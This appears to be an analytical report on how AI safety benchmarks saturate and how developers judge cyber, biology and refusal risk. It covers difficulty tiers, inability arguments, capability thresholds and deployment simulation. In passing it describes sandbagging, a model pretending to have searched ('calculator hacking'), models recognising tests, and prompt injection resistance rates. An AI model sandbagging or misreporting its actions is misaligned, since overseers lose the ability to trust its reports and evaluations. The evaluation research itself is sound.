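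Training on the difficulty tier being tested is the most likely explanation for some of OpenAI's results on *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. GPT-5.2 nearly saturated two of these tests, but OpenAI warned that both came from the same data it had used for training, so they did not measure resistance to new attacks. Later results in the GPT-5.6 card fit that warning. GPT-5.1 Thinking resisted 64.9% of known attacks through connected services, and GPT-5.2 Thinking resisted 97.1%. On stronger attacks through search and function calls, resistance rose only from 42.3% to 56.8%. On the logistic scale, resistance rose by 2.9 units for the known attacks and 0.6 for the stronger ones. The two sets of attacks also came through different channels, so training may not explain the whole difference.

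GPT-4.5's small gain over GPT-4o could be the result of refusing more requests of all kinds. It scored two points higher on the Challenging set, but the share of harmless XSTest requests it answered was four points lower. o1 beat GPT-4o by nine points on the Challenging set and also answered more harmless requests on both text tests, so a general increase in refusals cannot explain its lead. OpenAI reports the same combination of gains for GPT-6 Astra.

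A judge's errors can lower a model's score as well as raise it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. If nobody had read the responses, readers would have taken the drop for a decline in safety. Companies have less incentive to investigate a surprisingly good score, so errors that raise a score are probably more likely to go unnoticed.

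Evaluators need to run the checks together, because a single gain can have several causes. A new model might be safer, have seen similar items in training and also refuse more harmless requests. It might also score higher because it recognises the test, and new items would not reveal this if they looked as artificial as the old ones.

### What saturated tests can still reveal

A model's full response contains more information than a pass/fail score. Two models can both solve a problem, but one may go straight to the answer while the other first tries several approaches that fail. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether such differences on easy items can predict how well models will do on hard ones.

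The researchers simulated saturation using past models. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group as the reference for predicting the abilities of the next. An item counted as saturated if the three best reference models all solved it. The prediction methods received only the new models' correct solutions to these items, so they could not rely on counting mistakes. The researchers then used item response theory to measure each new model's actual ability on the remaining, harder items.

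The best method was pairwise judging, in which a language model compares two transcripts and decides which is better evidence of ability. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26. The baseline, which predicted that every new model would have the average ability of the reference models, had an error of 1.37, or 5.3 times as much. Squaring exaggerates the improvement, since in units of ability the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. The baseline is also easy to beat when models are improving, because it assumes no improvement. A forecast that extended the recent trend would have been harder to beat.

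Comparing transcripts in pairs seems important. Methods that scored one transcript at a time, or used simple features such as length, did not do significantly better than the baseline. Pairwise judging worked best in coding and cybersecurity. Its errors were also smaller than the baseline's in mathematics and science, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

The method failed badly when the first reasoning models became common in early 2025. In mathematics, its mean squared error was 0.24 for three ordinary models and 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose abilities it underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37. This kind of mistake would be especially serious in a dangerous-capability test, because the method would have underestimated models most just as they made an unusually large advance. A developer could treat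 a high prediction as an early warning, but a low prediction for a new type of model is not a good reason to relax safeguards.

The study did not cover tests of refusal or other behaviour, and transcripts may be less informative for these. Two refusals can be almost identical even if one model would give in after the next message. The models' reasoning might reveal more, for example if one recognises the harm at once and the other nearly complies. Someone would still have to test whether that difference predicts failures on harder requests.

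### Whether safety scores mainly track general capability

A safety score can also rise because the model has become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) measured how closely scores on common safety benchmarks tracked general capability and training compute across dozens of chat models, and found that many tracked them closely. Developers can therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, a danger the paper calls "safetywashing".

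Items in a difficulty tier can be hard for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. If a tier consists of long, confusing questions, more capable models will do better on it even if their developers have done no new safety work. The scores would be correct, but they would be poor evidence that the developers' safety research was succeeding.

One reply is that capability is sometimes part of safety. A model that can't understand a medical question can't answer it safely, and the patient benefits from a better answer whatever the cause. On this view, a high correlation between capability and safety scores is a problem for someone deciding which safety research to fund, but much less of a problem for someone choosing a model. The correlation also doesn't show that capability caused the improvement. Newer models tend to have had both more computing power and more safety training, so the two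 scores would rise together even if only the safety training made the models refuse more.

A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues point out. A test scored by a random judge would have almost no correlation and would measure nothing.

Later work suggests that the charge applies to some benchmarks but not others. In Ai2's analysis, the social bias test BBQ mostly measured reasoning, but WildJailbreak's harmful prompts did not. OpenAI's recent models also show that capability can improve without a similar improvement in safety scores. GPT-5.6 was a clear advance in cybersecurity capability, but OpenAI found that it did about as well as its predecessors on challenging harmful requests, except those involving gore.

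After reviewing 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that researchers have not adequately described how capability scores relate to robust safety. They recommend reporting the two separately instead of combining them in one score. Developers could also test the same model before and after its safety training. If the score on the hard tier rises much more than scores on general ability tests, the safety training is probably responsible. If most of the improvement was already there before that training began, the developer should not credit it to safety work.

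## Difficulty levels in tests of dangerous capability

When leading models pass almost every item on a refusal test, they may simply have become safer. On a dangerous-capability test, however, failure is the evidence of safety, so a test that every leading model passes no longer provides any. How reassuring a failure is depends on how hard the task is compared with causing the harm that evaluators fear.

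### The inability argument

Developers often defend a release by arguing that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, even without safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an *inability argument*. In its simplest form it runs:

1. Causing harm X requires the ability to do task T.
2. The model fails T, even when tested at its best.
3. Therefore the model cannot cause harm X.

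The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But if causing X requires the ability to do T, then everyone who can cause X can also do T, so T is no harder than causing X.

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could attack a small company whose software is years out of date, but they test whether it can break into a fully updated web browser. Most criminals who attack small companies couldn't do that, so a model that fails the test might still be able to attack the company.

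Passing a task works the other way round.

| Result | The harm requires the task, which is easier | The task uses the same skills as the harm but is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails | It cannot cause the harm | No conclusion |
| Model passes | No conclusion | It can probably cause the harm |

Hard tasks are good for showing that a model is dangerous, and easier ones for showing that it isn't. The ideal task for ruling out a harm is only slightly easier than causing the harm. If it is much easier, harmless models will soon pass it, and evaluators will lose their evidence of safety long before there is any danger.

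### A template for cyber risk

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could build one from a model's inability to help with cyberattacks. The developer has to do four things:

1. Choose *risk models*, each consisting of an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. The paper's main example is a data analyst or engineer with little knowledge of security who attacks critical national infrastructure.
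2. Choose *proxy tasks* that stand in for the attack. The paper uses capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, exercises in which the solver has to recover a hidden piece of text from a computer system.
3. Set a threshold at the score of the next tier of attacker. Here that is a "cybersecurity apprentice", with one to three years of professional experience.
4. Run the test, and show that it drew out the model's full ability.

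Suppose the non-experts solve 15% of the challenges using only internet search, and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts who also have the model solve 30%, it has helped them, but not to the apprentices' level. The threshold works only if the challenges are hard enough to separate the two groups. On very easy challenges, both might score over 90%, and the test could not detect a rise from one tier to the next. Goemans and colleagues would ideally set thresholds by having real people attempt the tasks, but they point out that study volunteers lack a real attacker's motives and constraints.

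No developer can test every possible attack, so the template starts with the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated abilities. If a model can't enable those, it is unlikely to enable harder ones, assuming that attacks which are easy for people are also easy for models. But Kordi and colleagues found only weak agreement between human and model difficulty in tests of knowledge and reasoning. If hacking is similar, a model could fail at a beginner's attack but manage an expert's, so it would be sensible to also test a few harder risk models.

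The requirement to test a model at its best is also hard to meet. Goemans and colleagues say that evaluators worried about sophisticated attackers should keep improving the prompts and tools, and train the model further on relevant examples, until more effort stops helping. They also discuss *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Ordinary reluctance can look like inability too. For example, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an assessment of a Meta coding model, describes several cases in which another model, gpt-oss-120b, gave general advice on a CTF challenge instead of trying to solve it.

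The template lists several other ways the argument could fail. Commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose tasks that their model does badly on. Governments might also keep some methods of attack secret, leaving developers unaware of a relevant risk. The paper recommends conservative thresholds, so that a modest improvement after release doesn't immediately make the model dangerous.

The template measures whether a model raises an attacker's skill, but Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that AI might also make attacks larger or more frequent. A model that fails every hard task could still help a criminal run thousands of easy attacks at once. Difficulty tiers don't capture that risk, because each attack may be simple.

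### Easy tasks and real targets

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake of inferring from success on easy tasks that a model could carry out a real attack. *PACEbench* (2025), a benchmark meant to be more realistic, points out that CTF challenges usually give the solver a target already known to be vulnerable. A real attacker may face many machines, most of them not vulnerable, and defences that detect or block attacks. PACEbench therefore varies the difficulty of the vulnerability, the complexity of the environment and the presence of defences.

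Features such as security measures can matter more than a test's overall difficulty rating. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on two simulated networks. The model completed a 32-step attack on one, called The Last Ones, in 7 of 10 attempts. It never completed the other, Doing Life, which has more security measures, although the card describes the two as similar in overall difficulty. If a company had tested only the first, it might have overestimated the model's ability against defended networks.

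Ten attempts are also too few to show that a model can't finish a simulation. A model that could finish a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts at Doing Life, so it may have been close to finishing.

### How evaluators grade cyber tasks

Evaluators use several scales to grade hacking tasks, and nearly all of them start from how hard the tasks are for people.

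*Competition level* is the simplest measure of difficulty. Organisers write challenges for particular contestants, such as students or professionals, and the evaluator adopts the organisers' labels. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models, notes that OpenAI's older CTF results mostly come from the "Professional" tier. An evaluator who uses these labels assumes that the organisers judged the difficulty well, and that a challenge for professionals also requires professional-level ability from a model.

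*Cybench* (2024), a set of 40 challenges from four competitions, measures difficulty by *first-solve time*, the time the first human team took to solve a challenge in a competition. This measure comes from actual performance, but it describes the fastest team rather than a typical one, so it depends on how many teams entered. If each team has a 1% chance of solving a challenge within an hour, the chance that at least one team does so is 87% with 200 teams but only 10% with ten.

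Recorded solve times can also be unreliable. Cybench lists 52 minutes for one challenge, although the announcement it relied on said that four teams had solved it 4 hours and 52 minutes into the competition. Organisers had released a second wave of challenges at the four-hour mark, and Cybench assumed this one was among them because it was labelled "easy". If the challenge had been available from the start, the correct time would be more than five times as long.

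*Expertise bands* describe who should be able to solve a task. AISI sorts its CTF challenges into four bands: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. These bands fit the inability argument well, because a safety case has to specify which attackers a model could help. But passing expert-level challenges doesn't show that a model has an expert's other skills, such as planning a long operation or staying unnoticed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on AISI's expert challenges, but the security company Irregular found that the model still had trouble coordinating attacks and avoiding detection.

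*Working time* is how long one skilled person would need. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic uses a system that scores tasks from 0 to 10, based on features such as the complexity of the code and the expertise needed. Easy tasks take less than 90 minutes, medium ones up to four hours, and hard ones longer. Anthropic calls these times "very rough" and says they describe an individual rather than the fastest team in a competition. A two-hour task on this scale is therefore probably easier than one with a two-hour first-solve time.

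METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, turned working time into a measure of ability called a *time horizon*. Analysts estimate how long each task takes a skilled person and then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(a(log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and H is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The curve has the same form as the two-parameter model in item response theory, except that human working time fixes each task's difficulty in advance. Requiring higher reliability greatly reduces the task length a model can handle. With a four-hour horizon and a slope *a* of 0.6, the model would reach an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less.

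In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months for cyber tasks, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At the slower rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to 2.8 hours in a year, and at the faster rate to 5.9 hours. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

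Time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for models. This seems reasonable on average, since longer tasks usually have more steps that can go wrong. But a person may spend days reading code that a model can read in minutes, and an expert may take only an hour to solve a problem that requires an insight the model never reaches. Cybench's labels have the same weakness, and the Code World Model report warns that they "do not always reflect AI model performance".

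The number of attempts also affects how hard a task appears, as it does on refusal tests. Anthropic allowed Opus 4.6 up to 30 tries, while the tests in the Code World Model report allowed ten. Allowing many attempts makes sense when arguing that a model can't do something, because a patient attacker can keep trying. Success on the first attempt matters more where each failure might alert a defender, which is one reason OpenAI reports it for a test of attacks on web applications.

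### Thresholds for stronger safeguards

Companies use difficulty levels to decide when a model needs stronger protections. OpenAI has two thresholds for cyber capability. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

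In July 2026, OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be High but not Critical. To rule out Critical, OpenAI gave the model widely used, hardened software, including browsers, and let it work for days. The model found promising leads and made partial progress but never produced a complete working attack on its own.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI expert-level challenges | 85.0% ± 11.6 | 95.0% ± 9.8 |
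| The Last Ones, completed | 2 of 10 attempts | 7 of 10 attempts |
| Doing Life, reached step 21 of 23 | 1 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 3 of 44 tasks | 5 of 44 tasks |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 5 of 80 tasks | 10 of 77 tasks |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 3 of 69 tasks | 4 of 67 tasks |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 of 12 tasks | 0 of 9 tasks |

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark tests whether models can find and exploit unknown flaws in current products. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95% of AISI's "expert" challenges but only 11% of FrontierCyber's "easy" tasks, so the name of a tier means little outside its own benchmark. The model also did slightly better on FrontierCyber's medium tasks than on its easy ones, though chance could easily explain the difference. It solved none of the nine Elite tasks, but this is weak evidence by itself, because a model with a true success rate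 of 28% would fail all nine about once in 20 times.

The test on hardened software matches the Critical threshold well, since OpenAI defines that level largely by attacks on such targets. The model's failure supports the claim that it was below Critical, but doesn't show that it was incapable of serious harm, because many real targets are poorly defended. AISI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack. OpenAI therefore kept the safeguards for a High model, and it describes all its test results as a lower bound on what the model might do.

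OpenAI tested only Sol on the hardened software. It extended the conclusion to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they did worse on easier tests such as its CTF challenges. This assumes that the three models would rank in the same order on the harder test, which is fairly safe within one model family but would be much riskier for models with different training.

OpenAI had recently made the CTF set harder. Models had solved most of the old challenges, so it picked 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved, even with a lot of computing power. This is adversarial filtering. On a refusal benchmark, it makes the screening model look less safe, but here it makes GPT-5.3-Codex look less capable, and therefore safer. It would be circular for a developer to select challenges its newest model failed and then cite those failures as proof of inability. OpenAI did not do this, and GPT-5.6 Sol went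 on to solve 96.7% of the new set.

OpenAI bases several of its thresholds for biological risk on how well human experts do. A model reaches the "High" level if it could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. On a set of 350 virology questions, the threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%. The GPT-5.6 models passed the thresholds on three of the four tests for High, and OpenAI applied that level as a precaution. The models passed none of the three tests for "Critical", which cover the design of proteins and DNA.

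On one of the biology tests, OpenAI also calculates the score with every refusal counted as a correct answer. GPT-5.4 scored 65% without this adjustment and 83.8% with it, so only the adjusted score is above the 80% threshold. The adjusted score probably overstates the model's knowledge, but overstating it is safer than understating it when a low score would justify weaker safeguards.

Results below a threshold can also become outdated quickly. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete, multi-stage attacks, according to Epoch AI's review. By June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had reached 36.7%. Later in 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached.

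### When models solve the top level

Cybench showed large differences between models for about a year and a half. Llama 4 Maverick solved seven of its 40 challenges with ten tries at each. The Code World Model report compared several openly available models and took their low scores as a sign of the limits of frontier models in general, which was too broad a conclusion. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic ran when given 30 tries at each. It succeeded on 93% of single attempts, compared with 60% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5.

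Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its cyber tests, and that the company "can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". The tests were not especially hard by then. In the five categories for which the system card lists difficulty levels, 29 challenges were easy, 15 were medium and 14 were hard, and none were in the top "Expert" band. Opus 4.6 still failed many of the most advanced tasks that Anthropic's security researchers gave it, so saturating the tests did not show that it could do everything an attacker might want.

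Two months later, Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench challenges Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts at each. In the model's card, Anthropic called the benchmark "no longer sufficiently informative" and turned to tasks based on real software. On CyberGym, where models must reproduce 1,507 known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is also essentially saturated, partly because its prompt doesn't make clear that models must use only the flaw they are given.

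A test on Firefox, a web browser, separated the two models much more clearly. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in an older version of Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model succeeded 181 times. The version of the test in the card starts each run from one of 50 categories of crash, but nearly all the successful runs ended up using the same two flaws, so the test contained far fewer than 50 separate problems. Removing what looks like the easiest route can also make a task easier for a weaker model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score unexpectedly improved when those two flaws were removed. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had identified them as promising and then got stuck, whereas without them it explored the other flaws more thoroughly.

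Two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, measure how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into an attack. ExploitBench gives credit for 16 steps towards a full attack on each of 41 flaws, so it can distinguish two models even when neither completes an attack. ExploitGym, which Anthropic describes as a follow-on to CyberGym, covers 898 flaws that developers have since fixed. By September 2026, Anthropic was highlighting four tests for Claude Mythos 5.1: these two, the Firefox test and one based on a large collection of open-source software.

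Some tasks in a new benchmark may be impossible. ExploitGym's builders told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of the software flaws it includes could lead to the kind of attack the test requires, so Epoch treats 65% as a perfect score. Failing an impossible task is not evidence of a model's limits. If evaluators don't know which tasks are impossible, a model that has reached the highest achievable score could appear to have plenty of room to improve.

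Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some commentators had concluded that the model was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch attributes that conclusion partly to tests of an early version and partly to the use of benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the newer tests.

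Epoch found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 organisations reported. In May 2026, soon after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the total was 262% above the 2025 average. But those companies also received up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with similar spending. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Evidence from real use avoids the artificial setting of a benchmark, but it makes a model's ability hard to separate from the effort people put into using it.

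A negative result can also change with the version of the model. An early snapshot of Mythos Preview failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial system. AISI later found that the released version completed Cooling Tower, which is probably the same simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. The card had described the early result as a lower bound, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

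### Judgement after the tests run out

AISI has built progressively harder cyber evaluations since 2023, but when a model passes an old test, a harder one doesn't automatically restore the evidence that the model is safe. If the old test was slightly easier than a serious attack and the new one is harder than the attack, the model's score will drop. The new test is then useful for comparing models, but the low score doesn't show that the model is unable to cause the harm, and it may already be able to. Low scores on a new benchmark are reassuring only if its tasks are necessary steps towards the harm.

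Anthropic faced this problem when it assessed whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. A score below 0.6 on a set of research tasks would have ruled this out, while a higher score would only have called for closer study. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, and its predecessor had already scored 0.604. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do the whole job. Two months later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview, mainly from using the model every day, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

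Models have also outgrown the hardest tests used by outside evaluators, in assessments of research ability as well as hacking. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests itself and relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. In November, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

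Expert judgement can account for weaknesses that a benchmark misses, such as poor planning over several weeks, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark score, particularly when the experts work for the company that wants to release the model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls Anthropic's decisions about its risk thresholds "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. He asks Anthropic to say what score on its biology tests would have changed its decision. That request is reasonable even when the final decision rests on judgement, because a company that commits to an answer before testing can't quietly move the threshold afterwards.

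Developers can also argue that a model's safeguards will prevent misuse, rather than that the model is incapable. Goemans and colleagues call this a *control* argument. Anthropic made this kind of argument in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic says allow it to offer Fable to everyone. A control argument needs evidence that the safeguards hold against people who are trying hard to get around them, so a test has to include difficult attacks on the safeguards. A near-perfect score is again the reassuring result.

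## From a hard-tier score to risk in actual use

Difficult attacks show how well a model holds up against people trying to make it fail. Most users aren't trying to do that, so a developer also needs to know how often the model fails in ordinary conversations. In April 2026 OpenAI published both kinds of result for GPT-5.5. The model passed 82.2% of the challenging cases about harassment. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies in ordinary ChatGPT traffic would break the harassment policy.

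### Two failure rates for one model

GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the challenging harassment cases, about 320 times the estimated rate for ordinary traffic. Both rates can be right because the benchmark rate is a share of difficult conversations about harassment, while the traffic estimate is a share of all turns, including requests for recipes, homework help and code.

The gap arises both because harassment rarely comes up and because the challenging cases are harder than typical ones. If 1% of all turns raise a question of harassment, the model fails 5.6% of those turns, and the challenging cases are about three times as hard as typical ones. If the share is 5%, the model fails 1.1% of those turns, and the challenging cases are about 16 times as hard. OpenAI did not publish this share, so readers can't tell how much each cause contributes. Turns as hard as the challenging set can make up at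 most 0.31% of traffic, however, because at that share they would account for every violation.

OpenAI warns that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic, because the set consists of cases that earlier models handled badly. Some of those failures were due to chance, but the set is still much harder than ordinary use.

The 0.056% estimate is also uncertain. It covers the model alone, and OpenAI expects its other safeguards to make the real rate lower. The company called the method experimental because replaying GPT-5.4's traffic with GPT-5.4 itself gave rates that differed, sometimes significantly, from the recorded ones. By July, OpenAI had changed the method so much that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 estimates against results after release. But even if the true rate were five times the estimate, the rate on the challenging set would still be more than 60 times as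 high as the true rate.

Grading errors affect both figures. GPT-5.5 had a 13.2% failure rate on the challenging "hate" cases. Its low score came from translation requests that OpenAI's policy allows, so anyone who used that rate to estimate risk would have counted acceptable translations as harm.

In ordinary traffic, a much smaller grading error can distort the result just as much. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 2,000, a model that never broke the policy would appear to have a violation rate of about 0.05%, nearly as high as the harassment estimate. OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours, so people need to read a sample of the flagged turns before anyone relies on the total.

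Three months later, GPT-5.5 had a perfect score on "hate", which OpenAI had by then merged with "harassment". The scores listed for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were identical to their old "hate" scores. All three had done worse on harassment, so a merged test should have lowered their scores. OpenAI seems to have reused the old figures. The most reliable comparison in that table is between GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 models.

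### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's estimates for ordinary traffic come from *deployment simulation*, which replays real conversations with a model that the company has not yet released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how it works:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users.
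2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
5. Grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of violations as the forecast.
6. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The researchers, all at OpenAI, used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They also checked whether scores on the challenging prompts could predict changes in real use. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7, about as well as tossing a coin. Thirteen cases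 is a small sample, but this is the most direct evidence available that a better score on a hard tier need not mean fewer failures in ordinary use.

Simulation was worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared it with a forecast that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on the overall measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. So far, developers can therefore use it mainly to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common.

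The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute the gap to differences between the simulated setup and the live product. They calculate that the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

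For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported a median error factor of 1.2 across categories. An error of that size would turn a true rate of 50 per 100,000 turns into an estimate of about 42 or 60. But OpenAI got this figure by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with the model's real replies, so it measures how faithful the simulation is. A forecast for a new model has another source of error, because people may use the new model differently. The largest errors were mostly in the rarest categories.

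Another advantage of simulation is that models are less likely to recognise it as a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. Those tests covered capability and behaviour such as scheming, but did not include the challenging prompts. Since the challenging prompts also come from real conversations, they may be harder to recognise than most tests.

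Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. That accuracy is enough to find large differences between companies' models, but not to rank models that are close together.

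### When the hard set and the simulation disagree

OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 includes both kinds of result for sexual content. They point in opposite directions.

| Failure rate for sexual content | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging prompts | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Simulated ordinary traffic | 0.05% | 0.07% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks very slightly safer on the challenging prompts, but its violations in simulated traffic rise by 40%, or about 20 per 100,000 turns. OpenAI judged that the absolute rate was still low and that the rise did not materially change the model's overall risk.

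The new failures may come from ordinary requests that the challenging set doesn't include. A set of past failures is better for checking whether the company has fixed old weaknesses than for finding new ones. Chance could also explain the disagreement. The 0.4-point improvement on the challenging prompts is tiny, and OpenAI tested the simulated changes at a level that flags about one unchanged category in ten, without correcting for the number of categories. Only two changes passed that test. The other was a fall in poor mental health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%.

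Gore shows the opposite pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the challenging prompts rose from 20% to 29.2%, but the simulation did not forecast a significant change for gore. A developer who had only the challenging scores would probably have investigated gore and ignored sexual content.

There is also no fixed ratio between failure rates on challenging prompts and simulated rates. GPT-5.5's failure rate on challenging prompts was about 110 times its simulated rate for sexual content in July, and about 320 times its estimated rate for harassment in April. The April and July simulations used different versions of the method, so their results can't be compared. OpenAI's forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore not reliable evidence of an improvement on GPT-5.5's 56.

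OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra gives no newer forecast of disallowed content in ordinary chats. It still reports results on the challenging prompts, with the same warning, but OpenAI simulated only its own employees' coding work. Across more than 54,000 of these coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's October update on two smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also includes the challenging prompts.

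### Weighting each tier by its share of traffic

Scores on difficulty tiers can be turned into an estimate for ordinary use if the evaluator knows how common each tier is:

expected failure rate = Σ (share of traffic in tier × failure rate in tier)

Suppose that 99.9% of turns are easy and the model fails 0.01% of them. The other 0.1% are hard, and the model fails 18% of those, close to GPT-5.5's rate on the challenging harassment cases. The expected failure rate is

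0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.18 = 0.00028, or about 0.028%.

Only one turn in a thousand is hard, but hard turns account for nearly two-thirds of the failures. If the developer halves the failure rate on hard turns to 9%, the overall rate falls by a third, to about 0.019%. The developer could accurately report half as many failures on the hard tier, but the average user would see a smaller improvement.

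The size of that improvement depends on the share of hard turns, which benchmark reports seldom give. The next table uses the same failure rates and varies the share.

| Share of turns that are hard | Failure rate overall | After halving failures on hard turns | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.012% | 0.011% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.028% | 0.019% | 32% |
| 1% | 0.190% | 0.100% | 47% |

An evaluator can estimate the share of real turns that belong in the hard tier by sorting a random sample of them into tiers. This is fairly simple when the hard tier has a written definition, such as requests that never state the harmful aim. If the builders instead defined the tier only by what certain models failed, the evaluator has to run the same models on the sample and count how many turns would have qualified.

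The easy tier can be an even larger source of uncertainty. A perfect score on 1,000 easy prompts is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which is 30 times the rate in the example and more than ten times the overall estimate. An evaluator would need about 30,000 easy prompts without a failure to lower that limit to 0.01%. A few hundred easy prompts are therefore too few to estimate risk in ordinary use, though developers have good reasons to stop running saturated tests.

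Williams and colleagues suggest a similar weighting as a way to study rare failures. A random sample of 100,000 turns would contain only about 100 of the hard turns in the example, and about 18 failures among them. If the evaluator deliberately samples 1,000 hard turns instead, about 180 will be failures, and the margin of error on the hard tier's failure rate shrinks by about two-thirds. The formula corrects for the extra hard turns in the sample. This works only if the evaluator can tell which turns are likely to be hard before running the new model.

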